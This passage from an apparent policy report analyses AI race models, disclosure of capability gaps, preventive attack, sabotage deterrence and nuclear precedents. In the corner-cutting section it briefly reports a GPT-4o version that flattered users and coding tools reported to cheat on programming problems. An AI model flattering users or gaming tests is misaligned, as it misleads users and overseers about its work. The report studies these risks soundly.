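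The model also assumes that a state unsure of its rival's capability still knows the correct probability of each possible value. In practice, a developer that greatly overestimates its rival may cut safety unnecessarily. Disclosure would then have a benefit that the comparison between public and private information leaves out.

### When a larger gap raises the risk

The results so far assume that only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster, for example because each side runs risky tests during the race. Each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so both become less careful.

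The risk can depend heavily on whether the loser's safety counts. In one example, the race is extremely decisive, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, μ is 1.44, and enmity is 0.9. If only the winner's safety counts, each state chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk is 20 percent. If the winner's and the loser's safety count equally, each chooses 0.44, and the risk rises to 56 percent.

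Similarly, the danger rises when one state is less concerned about disasters than its rival, because that state takes less care and its rival responds by cutting safety too.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. If enmity between the rivals is only moderate, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this line of work as finding that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

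A big lead may be less safe in practice than in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a follower that is far enough behind can't win by taking risks, so the leader can ignore it. A real follower can deploy a dangerous system without being first, and if it badly fears its rival's victory, it may prefer that gamble to losing safely.

Disclosing a large gap could therefore calm a mildly hostile rival but make a very hostile one more reckless. It could also affect whether the two can cooperate. Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution* that the size of the gap partly determines whether rivals can avoid a race by sharing knowledge.

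Trailing AI developers already release their models, many of which anyone can download. So assuming that the loser's safety also matters seems more realistic than assuming that only the winner's does.

### An experiment with human players

The models assume that players work out their best choices exactly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They paired participants online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

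The player with more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Winners and tied players then faced a risk of losing everything they had earned in the race. This risk was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe.

The game strongly rewards a small edge. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, each player earns 59 units if both always choose Safe. If one player chooses Unsafe once while the other always chooses Safe, that player wins the whole prize at a 10 percent risk of losing everything, and can expect about 99 units. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7 units.

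The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference.) Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

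They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same more than doubled.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded each player's first move. After choosing Unsafe themselves, however, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

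The rules may also explain part of the effect. A player who is sure to lose faces no risk of a setback, and Unsafe pays more in every round, so such a player has no reason to choose Safe. In the race models, by contrast, a disaster also harms the loser, so a trailing team has a reason to be careful.

The experiment also can't show whether ignorance makes a race safer, because both players could always see the gap. A direct test would hide the rival's position from some pairs and show it to others.

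### The same game played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave this game to seven language models, recorded 60 plays from each, and compared them with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe from 17 percent of the time (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Humans chose it 56 percent of the time. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were 22 and 33 percent.

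People and the models also reacted to different things. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on each group's decisions and measured which facts it relied on to predict the next choice. For people, the rival's last move was the most useful by far, with 48 percent of the total weight. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players was the most useful, with 44 percent, while the rival's last move had only 4 percent. For two of the Gemini models, the maximum risk was the most useful.

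In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano behaved roughly as the human study would suggest, choosing Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets into the lead, so this doesn't show that leading made the model take more risks.

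Changing the instructions often affected the models' choices more than anything that happened in the race. Replacing the most cautious description of the executive with the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. They describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they used. The results are weak evidence of how governments or companies would respond to news of a gap, and here too the players could see each other's progress.

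### Signs of corner-cutting at AI companies

Evidence from real companies is less controlled but more direct. Brundage argued in September 2025, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that competition was already leading AI companies to cut corners. One of his examples was outside testing. Companies reported giving testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, while two years earlier they had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

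He acknowledges that better and faster testing could explain some of that change, but argues that if it explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known or easily found problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on programming problems.

His other example is security. Researchers at RAND found that the leading companies were years from reliable protection against skilled state hackers, though those companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Weak security would also make it hard for a leader to keep its progress private.

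These examples are consistent with the race models, but they don't show that knowing a rival's position caused the haste. Companies also hurry to please customers and investors, and Brundage doesn't compare companies that knew a lot about their rivals with companies that knew little.

The companies' own policies provide more direct evidence that they respond to each other. Brundage writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in writing that they might relax their safeguards if other developers did. This resembles the copying in the experiment with human players, and it depends on what a company knows about its rivals' safety work rather than their capabilities. A company that can't see its rivals' safeguards may wrongly assume the rivals have dropped them, and then drop its own. Proof that the rivals were still careful would prevent that mistake, and could be given without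 revealing how close the race was. But under these policies, proof that one company had cut back its safeguards would allow the others to do the same.

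## Whether a lead would be worth fighting over

A government has reason to launch a preventive attack only if it expects its rival's lead to become decisive and believes force would prevent that. The examples so far used assumed values for how much the trailing side would lose by waiting and could gain by fighting, but specialists disagree about both in the case of AI.

Burdette and Demelash, whose research RAND published, developed a framework for judging the risk. Clark quotes their four variables:

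- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well each kind of preventive attack would work
- how much each would cost
- whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable

A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows how such variables interact. Let L be the share of the prize that a state would lose if its rival gained a decisive advantage and used it. Let q be the chance that the rival's lead will become decisive, r the chance that the rival would then exploit it, and s the chance that an attack now would prevent this. If attacking costs k, including any retaliation, it pays only when

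q × r × s × L > k.

Suppose L is 0.4 and each of the three chances is 0.5. The attack then saves 0.05 of the prize on average, so it makes sense only if the losses from attacking are smaller than that. If leaders were certain that the lead would be decisive and that the rival would exploit it, the attack would save 0.2 on average, and they would accept losses four times as large.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

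A state that can destroy its rival's cities can still resist that rival, however far behind it is in AI. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, the leading state would have to destroy that power's weapons before they were launched, intercept them in flight, or do some of both.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make such an attack feasible. He thinks a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. The attacker must stop its victim from launching on warning, find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept whatever is left, all at the same time. It must also overcome the long-standing reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could weaken that reluctance, because they would allow smaller warheads and might reduce deaths from millions to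 tens of thousands.

His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a country can add a missile for $1 million and its rival has to spend $10 million to intercept it, the rival can't keep up. The rival could keep up if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000.

That example depends on the interceptor's price falling a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

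Even a tenfold fall in costs may be hard to achieve. Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI did all of this work for free, their total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of their spending goes to production, including technicians, engineers, materials and parts. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale expects parts to get much cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

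In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence possible. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work correctly the first time, and nobody could test the whole attack beforehand.

Suppose a state has 200 nuclear weapons and its rival has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one in a strike. If those chances are independent, the rival has only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. If the rival's missile defences also stop 90 percent of any surviving weapons, the chance that nothing gets through rises to 82 percent. But that falls to 37 percent if the true chance of destroying each weapon is 95 percent. Combining a strike with missile defence helps the attacker a great deal, as Pimpale expects, but the attacker's leaders would have to risk their cities on an estimate they couldn't check.

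The two disagree partly about how easily the threatened state could respond.

| The attacker's task | How AI could help, according to Pimpale | How the other side could respond, according to Fearon |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Satellites that detect wakes by radar or see up to 200 metres down with lasers, and underwater drones that follow the submarines | Use decoys, hide nuclear torpedoes on the seabed, or keep submarines in large lakes |
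| Find mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | Use decoys and hide weapons in buried stores |
| Prevent a launch on warning | Software attacks that confuse warning systems, and missiles that cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes | Cut command systems off from outside networks and use printed code tables |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Use missiles that change course at random, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country beforehand |

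The trailing state's simplest response is to build more weapons, but Pimpale replies that each new silo might cost it more than the leader pays to defeat it. This is a serious problem for a state that relies on silos and missiles, but less so for one that uses decoys or smuggled bombs, and Pimpale doesn't discuss smuggling. Some of Fearon's responses are themselves dangerous, though. A country that hides nuclear bombs in its rival's cities may keep its deterrent, but an accident or a discovery could start the war it was trying to prevent.

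Fearon's argument is stronger for the near future, because the leader would have to build and combine several enormous systems while its rival adapted. Pimpale's argument would become stronger if AI made the leader's factories much faster as well as cheaper. Neither argument shows that a lead of a few months would be enough.

### Advantages that fall short of conquest

Fearon thinks even a huge economic lead would give a country little power to coerce a nuclear state. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker.

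Smaller gains are still possible. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks one side's conventional operations could become much more effective for a while if it could both remove its rival's hackers from its own systems and disable the rival's communications. Such advantages could make an attack more tempting even if they didn't leave the other side helpless.

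A government might also fight to avoid losing influence, even if nobody could conquer it. In the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that leaders might see falling behind in AI as a threat to their country's position as a leading power. He adds in a footnote that enthusiasts think AGI could provide explosive economic growth and tools for manipulating a rival's political system, as well as offensive weapons and strategic defences. Fearon's nuclear argument doesn't rule out that kind of manipulation, but he considers the extreme version fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division.

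*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion about power in general. It argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence, and do so more cheaply than it could by other means. Sometimes this might not work at all. If the paper is right, power would probably shift slowly enough for the two sides to keep adjusting their bargain.

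Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote a chapter in the volume, don't expect major powers to reach important AI milestones at substantially different times. They add that nobody would be sure how large a lead was or how long it would last, which would make governments less likely to attempt dramatic changes. On this view, uncertainty would discourage the leader as well as its rival. But Vaynman and Volpe treat this as a premise and give little evidence for it.

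### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang think states will attack AI projects if they have to. In 2025 they introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, for example by secretly damaging a training run or bombing the data centres. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make such a bid.

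*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that states are already in this situation and that they should try to make it more stable. The first could be true even if the second is false, because governments might be ready to sabotage each other's projects without this making anyone safer.

IAPS also points out that the threat could come from Russia. China can hope to catch up with the United States in AI, but Russia has little chance of competing, so it may have more reason to sabotage the leader. The lag between the United States and China doesn't measure the risk of Russian sabotage.

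The threat works only if rivals know enough about each other. A state has to find out that a dangerous project exists and how close it is to success before it can decide when to act. The project's owner must also believe that the rival could find out and would respond, or the threat won't stop it.

Suppose a training run will take six months, and a rival needs two months to prepare an attack. If the rival learns the run's purpose two months in, it has time to act. If it learns five months in, the run will finish a month before the attack is ready. Pimpale likewise thinks sabotage works only if it comes early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained the systems it needs.

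The best time to attack is therefore also when the evidence is weakest. A data centre is hard to hide, but rivals can't tell from its appearance what it is training. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment, so rivals may have no obvious point at which to strike. Depending on how willing it is to act on weak evidence, a state might let a dangerous project finish or attack a harmless one.

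Openness would make both mistakes less likely, so deterrence by sabotage conflicts with keeping rivals ignorant. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that a visible weapons programme is easier to deter. But a leader that showed its rivals exactly when and where to attack would have to trust them not to attack a project that threatened nobody.

### Whether an attack would work

An attack on a single data centre might not delay the leader for long. Mueller argues that the American AI industry is so large and diverse that crippling it by force would take more than a few small strikes. He also notes that an attacker can choose the weakest of many targets, including chip factories, power supplies, software and researchers. He expects China's more centralised industry to present different targets.

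In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But destroying a data centre does not necessarily destroy the models trained there, because their owner can keep copies elsewhere.

Cyberattacks may be cheaper, but Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations and have mostly served tactical purposes. He thinks AI will change the reasons they fell short, some more than others. Past failures are therefore only a rough guide to what an AI-assisted attack could do.

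Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a threat. If a training run fails, its owner may not know whether to blame a foreign hacker or its own engineers. Fearon describes the same uncertainty in military systems and suggests it could make both sides more reluctant to start complex operations. But a developer that blames its own engineers may fix the problem and try again, without learning that its rivals wanted it to stop.

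Successful sabotage may only delay the leader. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and an attack halts its progress for four months. If the follower keeps working, the lag falls to two months. If the leader then retaliates and halts the follower for four months, the lag returns to six months, and both have lost four months of progress.

Retaliation might not be evenly matched. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI programme in exchange for greater damage to the leader's. To deter such a state, the leader might have to threaten something beyond AI, such as a wider military attack. That threat is less believable because carrying it out could lead to a much larger war.

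Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models these choices with game theory. In his one-round game, the expected outcome is mutual sabotage. This resembles MAIM, but a single round leaves out the long exchange of attacks and repairs that sabotage could cause. When he adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control over AI, the players may have reason to cooperate.

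*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter a rival's new weapons whether or not it wins the race. In the formula, a better-protected industry lowers s, the chance that an attack succeeds, and better countermeasures lower L, how much either side can lose to the other.

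### When an attack is most likely

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for how pressure to attack might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same two conclusions.

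Their first variable is a good guide to when the danger would be greatest. In the passage that Clark quotes, they say a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Rapid change leaves less time to build defences or negotiate, and a lasting benefit means the loser can't simply wait and recover.

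The other variables could make conflict more or less likely. A secret cyberattack may carry little risk but achieve little, while bombing data centres could do more damage and start a war between nuclear powers. A government that expected its rival to treat it fairly would see little need for even an effective, low-risk attack. Leaders who think conflict is inevitable have less to lose by starting it early.

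Mueller suggests another reason China might not attack. China could let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the technology, and try to put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system that belonged to a private company. An attack could then destroy research that China expected to benefit from.

The finding about monopolies may hold even though the trailing side has more to fear, because a state that already has AGI may know more about what AGI can do and have better weapons for stopping others. Suppose each side would lose 0.4 of the prize if the other gained and exploited a decisive advantage, and each thinks the other would exploit one with a 50 percent chance. The trailing side thinks the leader has a 50 percent chance of gaining that advantage and that an attack has a 30 percent chance of preventing it, so attacking would save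 it 0.03 of the prize. If the leader puts the corresponding chances for its rival at 80 and 70 percent, attacking would save it about 0.11. If an attack costs 0.1, only the leader attacks. These numbers are invented, and Burdette and Demelash's conclusion is a judgement about scenarios that have never occurred.

If they are right, hiding the leader's progress deals with only the smaller danger. The larger danger is that the leader attacks because it learns that its rival is catching up, so the follower would have a reason to hide its progress too. American officials already have to consider whether they would attack a rival. CNAS recommends that they practise deciding when and how to act against a Chinese AGI project.

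### How beliefs differ from reality

Mueller says the AI race would cause more wars only if it gave leaders a motive to attack and deterrence failed. He points out that the world has always had plenty of hostility between states but few wars, because attacking usually looks too harmful to the attacker or too unlikely to succeed.

Both conditions depend on what leaders believe. Mueller expects the pace of AI progress and its actual effects to matter less than what leaders expect them to be. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare describe a similar problem in the causes of war generally, where a real advantage from striking first is very rare but states often think they have found one.

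RAND's *Infinite Potential* examines how such beliefs might affect advice to an American president. It covers six runs of Two Moonshots, one of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants received intelligence reports about a crisis and discussed what the United States should do, guided by a simulated national security adviser. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's prediction, but the exercise can't show whether changing someone's belief would have changed their advice, and it covers only the American side.

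Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack under three headings. A state can protect and preempt, threaten and respond, or reassure and reward.

Protection means making an attack less likely to work. A government can guard or hide important sites, spread work across them and prepare to repair damage quickly. These steps don't depend on promises, but someone has to pay for them in advance, and private companies may resist measures that slow them down. Under protection, Mueller also includes attacking the rival's weapons before it can use them, which could start the conflict the government wants to avoid.

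Threats of retaliation may be cheaper because large states already have armies and nuclear weapons. They are most believable as a response to a major strike. A rival may doubt that the United States would respond violently to a small cyberattack, especially if nobody could prove who did it. Drawing a clear line can make a threat more believable, but the rival also learns how far it can safely go.

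Reassurance is meant to make peace look better than an attack. It could include sharing technology, being more open about AI projects, or leaving those projects vulnerable to attack so that rivals know they could respond to a betrayal. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a warning that a desperate state may start a disastrous war. But he doesn't expect reassurance to change suspicious rivals' minds quickly, since they will notice whatever seems to confirm their fears.

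The three methods can interfere with one another. Hardening data centres makes them harder to sabotage, but it also removes the vulnerability that might have reassured a rival. Better ways to identify the source of a cyberattack avoid this problem because they don't threaten anyone's AI programme. They make threats of retaliation more believable and could stop a government from blaming the wrong country.

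### What disclosure would do

Learning how powerful AI really is would calm leaders who overrate it, but could alarm those who underrate it. Suppose an attack costs 0.05 of the prize, L is 0.4 and the other two chances are 50 percent. Leaders who think a rival's lead has an 80 percent chance of becoming decisive expect an attack to save 0.08 of the prize, so they attack. If good evidence lowers their estimate to 30 percent, the expected saving falls to 0.03, and they don't attack because that is less than the cost.

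Evidence that raised the figure from 30 to 80 percent would have the opposite effect. The value of openness therefore depends largely on whether Fearon or Pimpale is closer to right about how much military power AI can provide.

Publishing the length of the lag would not settle that question. A government told it is eight months behind still doesn't know whether its submarines are safe. If it already believes any lead will be decisive, the figure may frighten it. Evidence about the limits of AI in war would be more reassuring, but some of that evidence concerns the leader's most secret weapons. A leader would also have reason to play down its strength whether or not it was planning an attack.

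A leader could train a powerful model in secret, but it would have trouble hiding some of the equipment it would need, such as tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A trailing state that trusted Fearon's account could wait for such signs before deciding that its deterrent was in danger. One that trusted Pimpale's might not want to wait, because sabotage would no longer work once the signs appeared. Pimpale expects that if governments merely believe AI could defeat nuclear forces, they will build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning and target each other's AI industries.

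Mueller therefore advises a leading country not to oversell the military power of AGI when its rival is insecure. This advice is straightforward if the power is exaggerated, but if the power is real, following it means keeping quiet about a danger the rival may later discover for itself. In either case, he doubts the American government could lower expectations much, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to raise them.

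## What past weapons programmes show about secrecy and attack

Since 1945 several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme without knowing how far it had got. Many of their intelligence estimates are now public, so we can check how accurate they were.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. American analysts had expected a longer lag. By July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable, which implied a lag of eight years. It repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

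The analysts knew their evidence was poor, and in an earlier report had called any estimate of Soviet production ten years ahead "at best educated guesswork". Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces a forecast whose drafters could not determine how far the project had got. But they had learned that Soviet leaders were seriously worried about slow progress in the summer of 1947, which seemed to support a late date.

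They also had a clue pointing the other way. A July 1949 estimate, published by the National Security Archive, mentions a new Soviet plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium. Its drafters warned that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract. The bomb the Soviets tested the next month used plutonium.

Soviet leaders misjudged the Americans too. According to *JOE-1* (2009), they wanted to keep their first nuclear test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work, and they did not know that the Americans could detect a nuclear explosion from abroad. Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that an interim detection network had been running routinely only since spring 1949. President Truman announced the Soviet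 test on 23 September, which History News Network notes denied Moscow the chance to announce it in triumph. Four months later he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, so Soviet leaders had been right to expect a reaction.

### How spying shortened the lag

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies passed Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. The most valuable item was the design of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it sustains a chain reaction. Because the design came from two separate spies, Soviet leaders were more confident that it wasn't American disinformation, and they copied it for their first bomb.

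The stolen design also helped the Soviets get round a shortage of good uranium ore, which the United States and its allies had tried to buy up around the world. A simpler type of bomb needs uranium-235, which the Soviets could have separated from their poor ore only slowly and at great expense. The stolen design used plutonium instead, and their ore was good enough for making that.

Some of the information that helped the Soviet bomb project was public. In August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of its own bomb project, partly to show former employees what they were free to discuss. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. The Soviets had also learned from American secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans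 must be working on a bomb.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spies probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without them. Exactly how much time they saved is unknown. American analysts also overestimated the US lead because they did not yet know how much Moscow had stolen.

The trailing side therefore knew far more about the leader than the leader knew about it, and it responded by copying the bomb rather than attacking. This fits Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that a rival that can steal the leader's research has less reason to fight.

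### Why the United States did not attack first

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy a hostile country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. His reasoning matches the leader's temptation to attack in the model of preventive war, since the United States expected to lose a large advantage and no treaty could reliably prevent the loss.

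But an attack might not have worked. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded by occupying much of Western Europe. NSC 68, a secret policy paper from 1950, argued that atomic strikes alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September.

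The mistaken forecast probably helped to keep the peace, because a threat expected in 1953 seemed less urgent in 1948. When the Soviet test ended that ignorance, the United States had well over a hundred bombs and the Soviet Union had barely begun to build an arsenal, but the United States still did not attack. Ignorance was therefore at most one cause of its restraint, and the harm a war would do was probably a more important one.

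### Osirak in 1981 and Iraq in 2003

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Israel already had undeclared nuclear weapons, and Iraq was years from having any. The Israeli government believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. It also expected the reactor to start running within months, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

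Whether Osirak could have produced a bomb is still in dispute. International inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to remove plutonium unnoticed. But inspection has often failed to protect a programme from attack. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, and several of those programmes were officially peaceful and open to inspectors.

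After Israel's raid, Iraq began a larger effort to enrich uranium and hid it to avoid another attack. The secrecy worked for about ten years. Outsiders discovered the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

This discovery made Iraq's later denials harder to believe. In October 2002, American intelligence estimated that Iraq could build a bomb within a year if it obtained the material abroad, and otherwise between 2007 and 2009. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

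Debs and Monteiro use this war to illustrate their theory, in which a state may attack on suspicion because its rival could be arming in secret. Their theory also implies that effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. The earlier example shows why. The leader secretly attempted a leap 25 percent of the time, and the trailing side, unable to tell when, attacked 75 percent of the time. Three quarters of the attacks therefore hit a leader that had attempted nothing.

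Now suppose attacking becomes more effective, so it is worth 0.45 of the prize to the trailing side instead of 0.4. An attack is then justified if the chance that the leader is attempting a leap is at least 12.5 percent, down from 25 percent, and the leader attempts one only 12.5 percent of the time. The threat has made real programmes rarer, but the trailing side can't see this and attacks as often as before, so seven eighths of its attacks are now mistakes.

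Iraq also suggests that better information may not be enough to prevent such wars. Inspectors returned there in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 their chief nuclear inspector, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American leaders either did not believe the inspectors or had other reasons for war, such as removing Saddam Hussein.

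After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to admit inspectors. Leaving doubt about Iraq's weapons may have protected the country from Iran, but it also helped to provoke the United States.

### When a programme looks nearly finished

Many countries have had nuclear programmes that nobody attacked, so the existence of a programme is a poor predictor of an attack. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, argue that the estimated time to completion matters more. In their model, a programme must pass through two stages while a stronger rival watches. The rival sometimes learns which stage the programme is in, and then attacks only if it has reached the second. If the rival goes long enough without news,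 it may attack because it suspects the programme has reached that stage.

Suppose a programme has a 20 percent chance each year of completing the first stage. After that, it has a 20 percent chance each year of producing a bomb, starting in the year it completes the first stage. If no bomb has appeared and the rival has heard nothing, the chance that the programme is now in the second stage is 17 percent after one year, 29 percent after two and 50 percent after five. Silence therefore becomes more worrying every year, because the programme may be advancing without anyone hearing of it. In the earlier example of leaks, silence was reassuring because news of a leap would often have leaked.

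The next table applies Bas and Coe's formulas to this programme and two kinds of rival. An impatient rival attacks after one year without news, and a patient one attacks only if it has proof that the programme is in the second stage. The percentages show how likely each outcome is.

| Rival | Chance per year of learning the stage | Programme produces a bomb | Attack in the second stage | Mistaken attack in the first stage |
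|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 20% | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| Impatient | 80% | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| Patient | 20% | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Patient | 80% | 24% | 76% | 0% |

Better information makes an impatient rival slightly less likely to attack, because the rival more often learns that the programme is still at an early stage. A patient rival becomes much more likely to attack, because it more often learns that the programme is in the second stage. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring usually makes mistaken wars less likely but war in general more likely, except when monitoring is poor and the rival is impatient.

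The historical data broadly fit the model. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that Bas and Coe examined 219 peacetime cases. Preventive attacks were rare even when intelligence put the programme less than four years from success. They followed in about 6 percent of those cases, compared with 1.9 percent when success seemed further away. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to consider an attack seriously when success seemed near.

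These figures describe what governments believed about a programme, which may be far from the truth. Five days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was nearly four years away.

### Iran just short of a bomb

Iran openly showed how close it was to a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) examines its strategy during the Middle East conflict that began in October 2023. At that point Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within weeks. American intelligence judged until mid-2024 that Iran was not doing the other work needed to produce a testable device.

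Iranian officials hoped this ability would deter an attack. During the conflict they threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines. At first this seems to have discouraged a stronger American response to attacks by Iran's allies. As its allies and missiles proved weaker than expected in 2024, Iran came to see the programme as something it had to protect. It quietly did more work on weapons while trying to reduce tensions. Israel and the United States bombed the programme in June 2025, and a wider campaign against Iran began in 2026.

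The article applies an argument by Tristan Volpe that helps explain the failure. A country close to a bomb can easily threaten to build one, but it has trouble convincing others that it won't if they meet its demands. Iran's enemies therefore had little reason to expect Iran to refrain from building a bomb if they left its programme alone. More information about Iran's uranium would not have solved this commitment problem.

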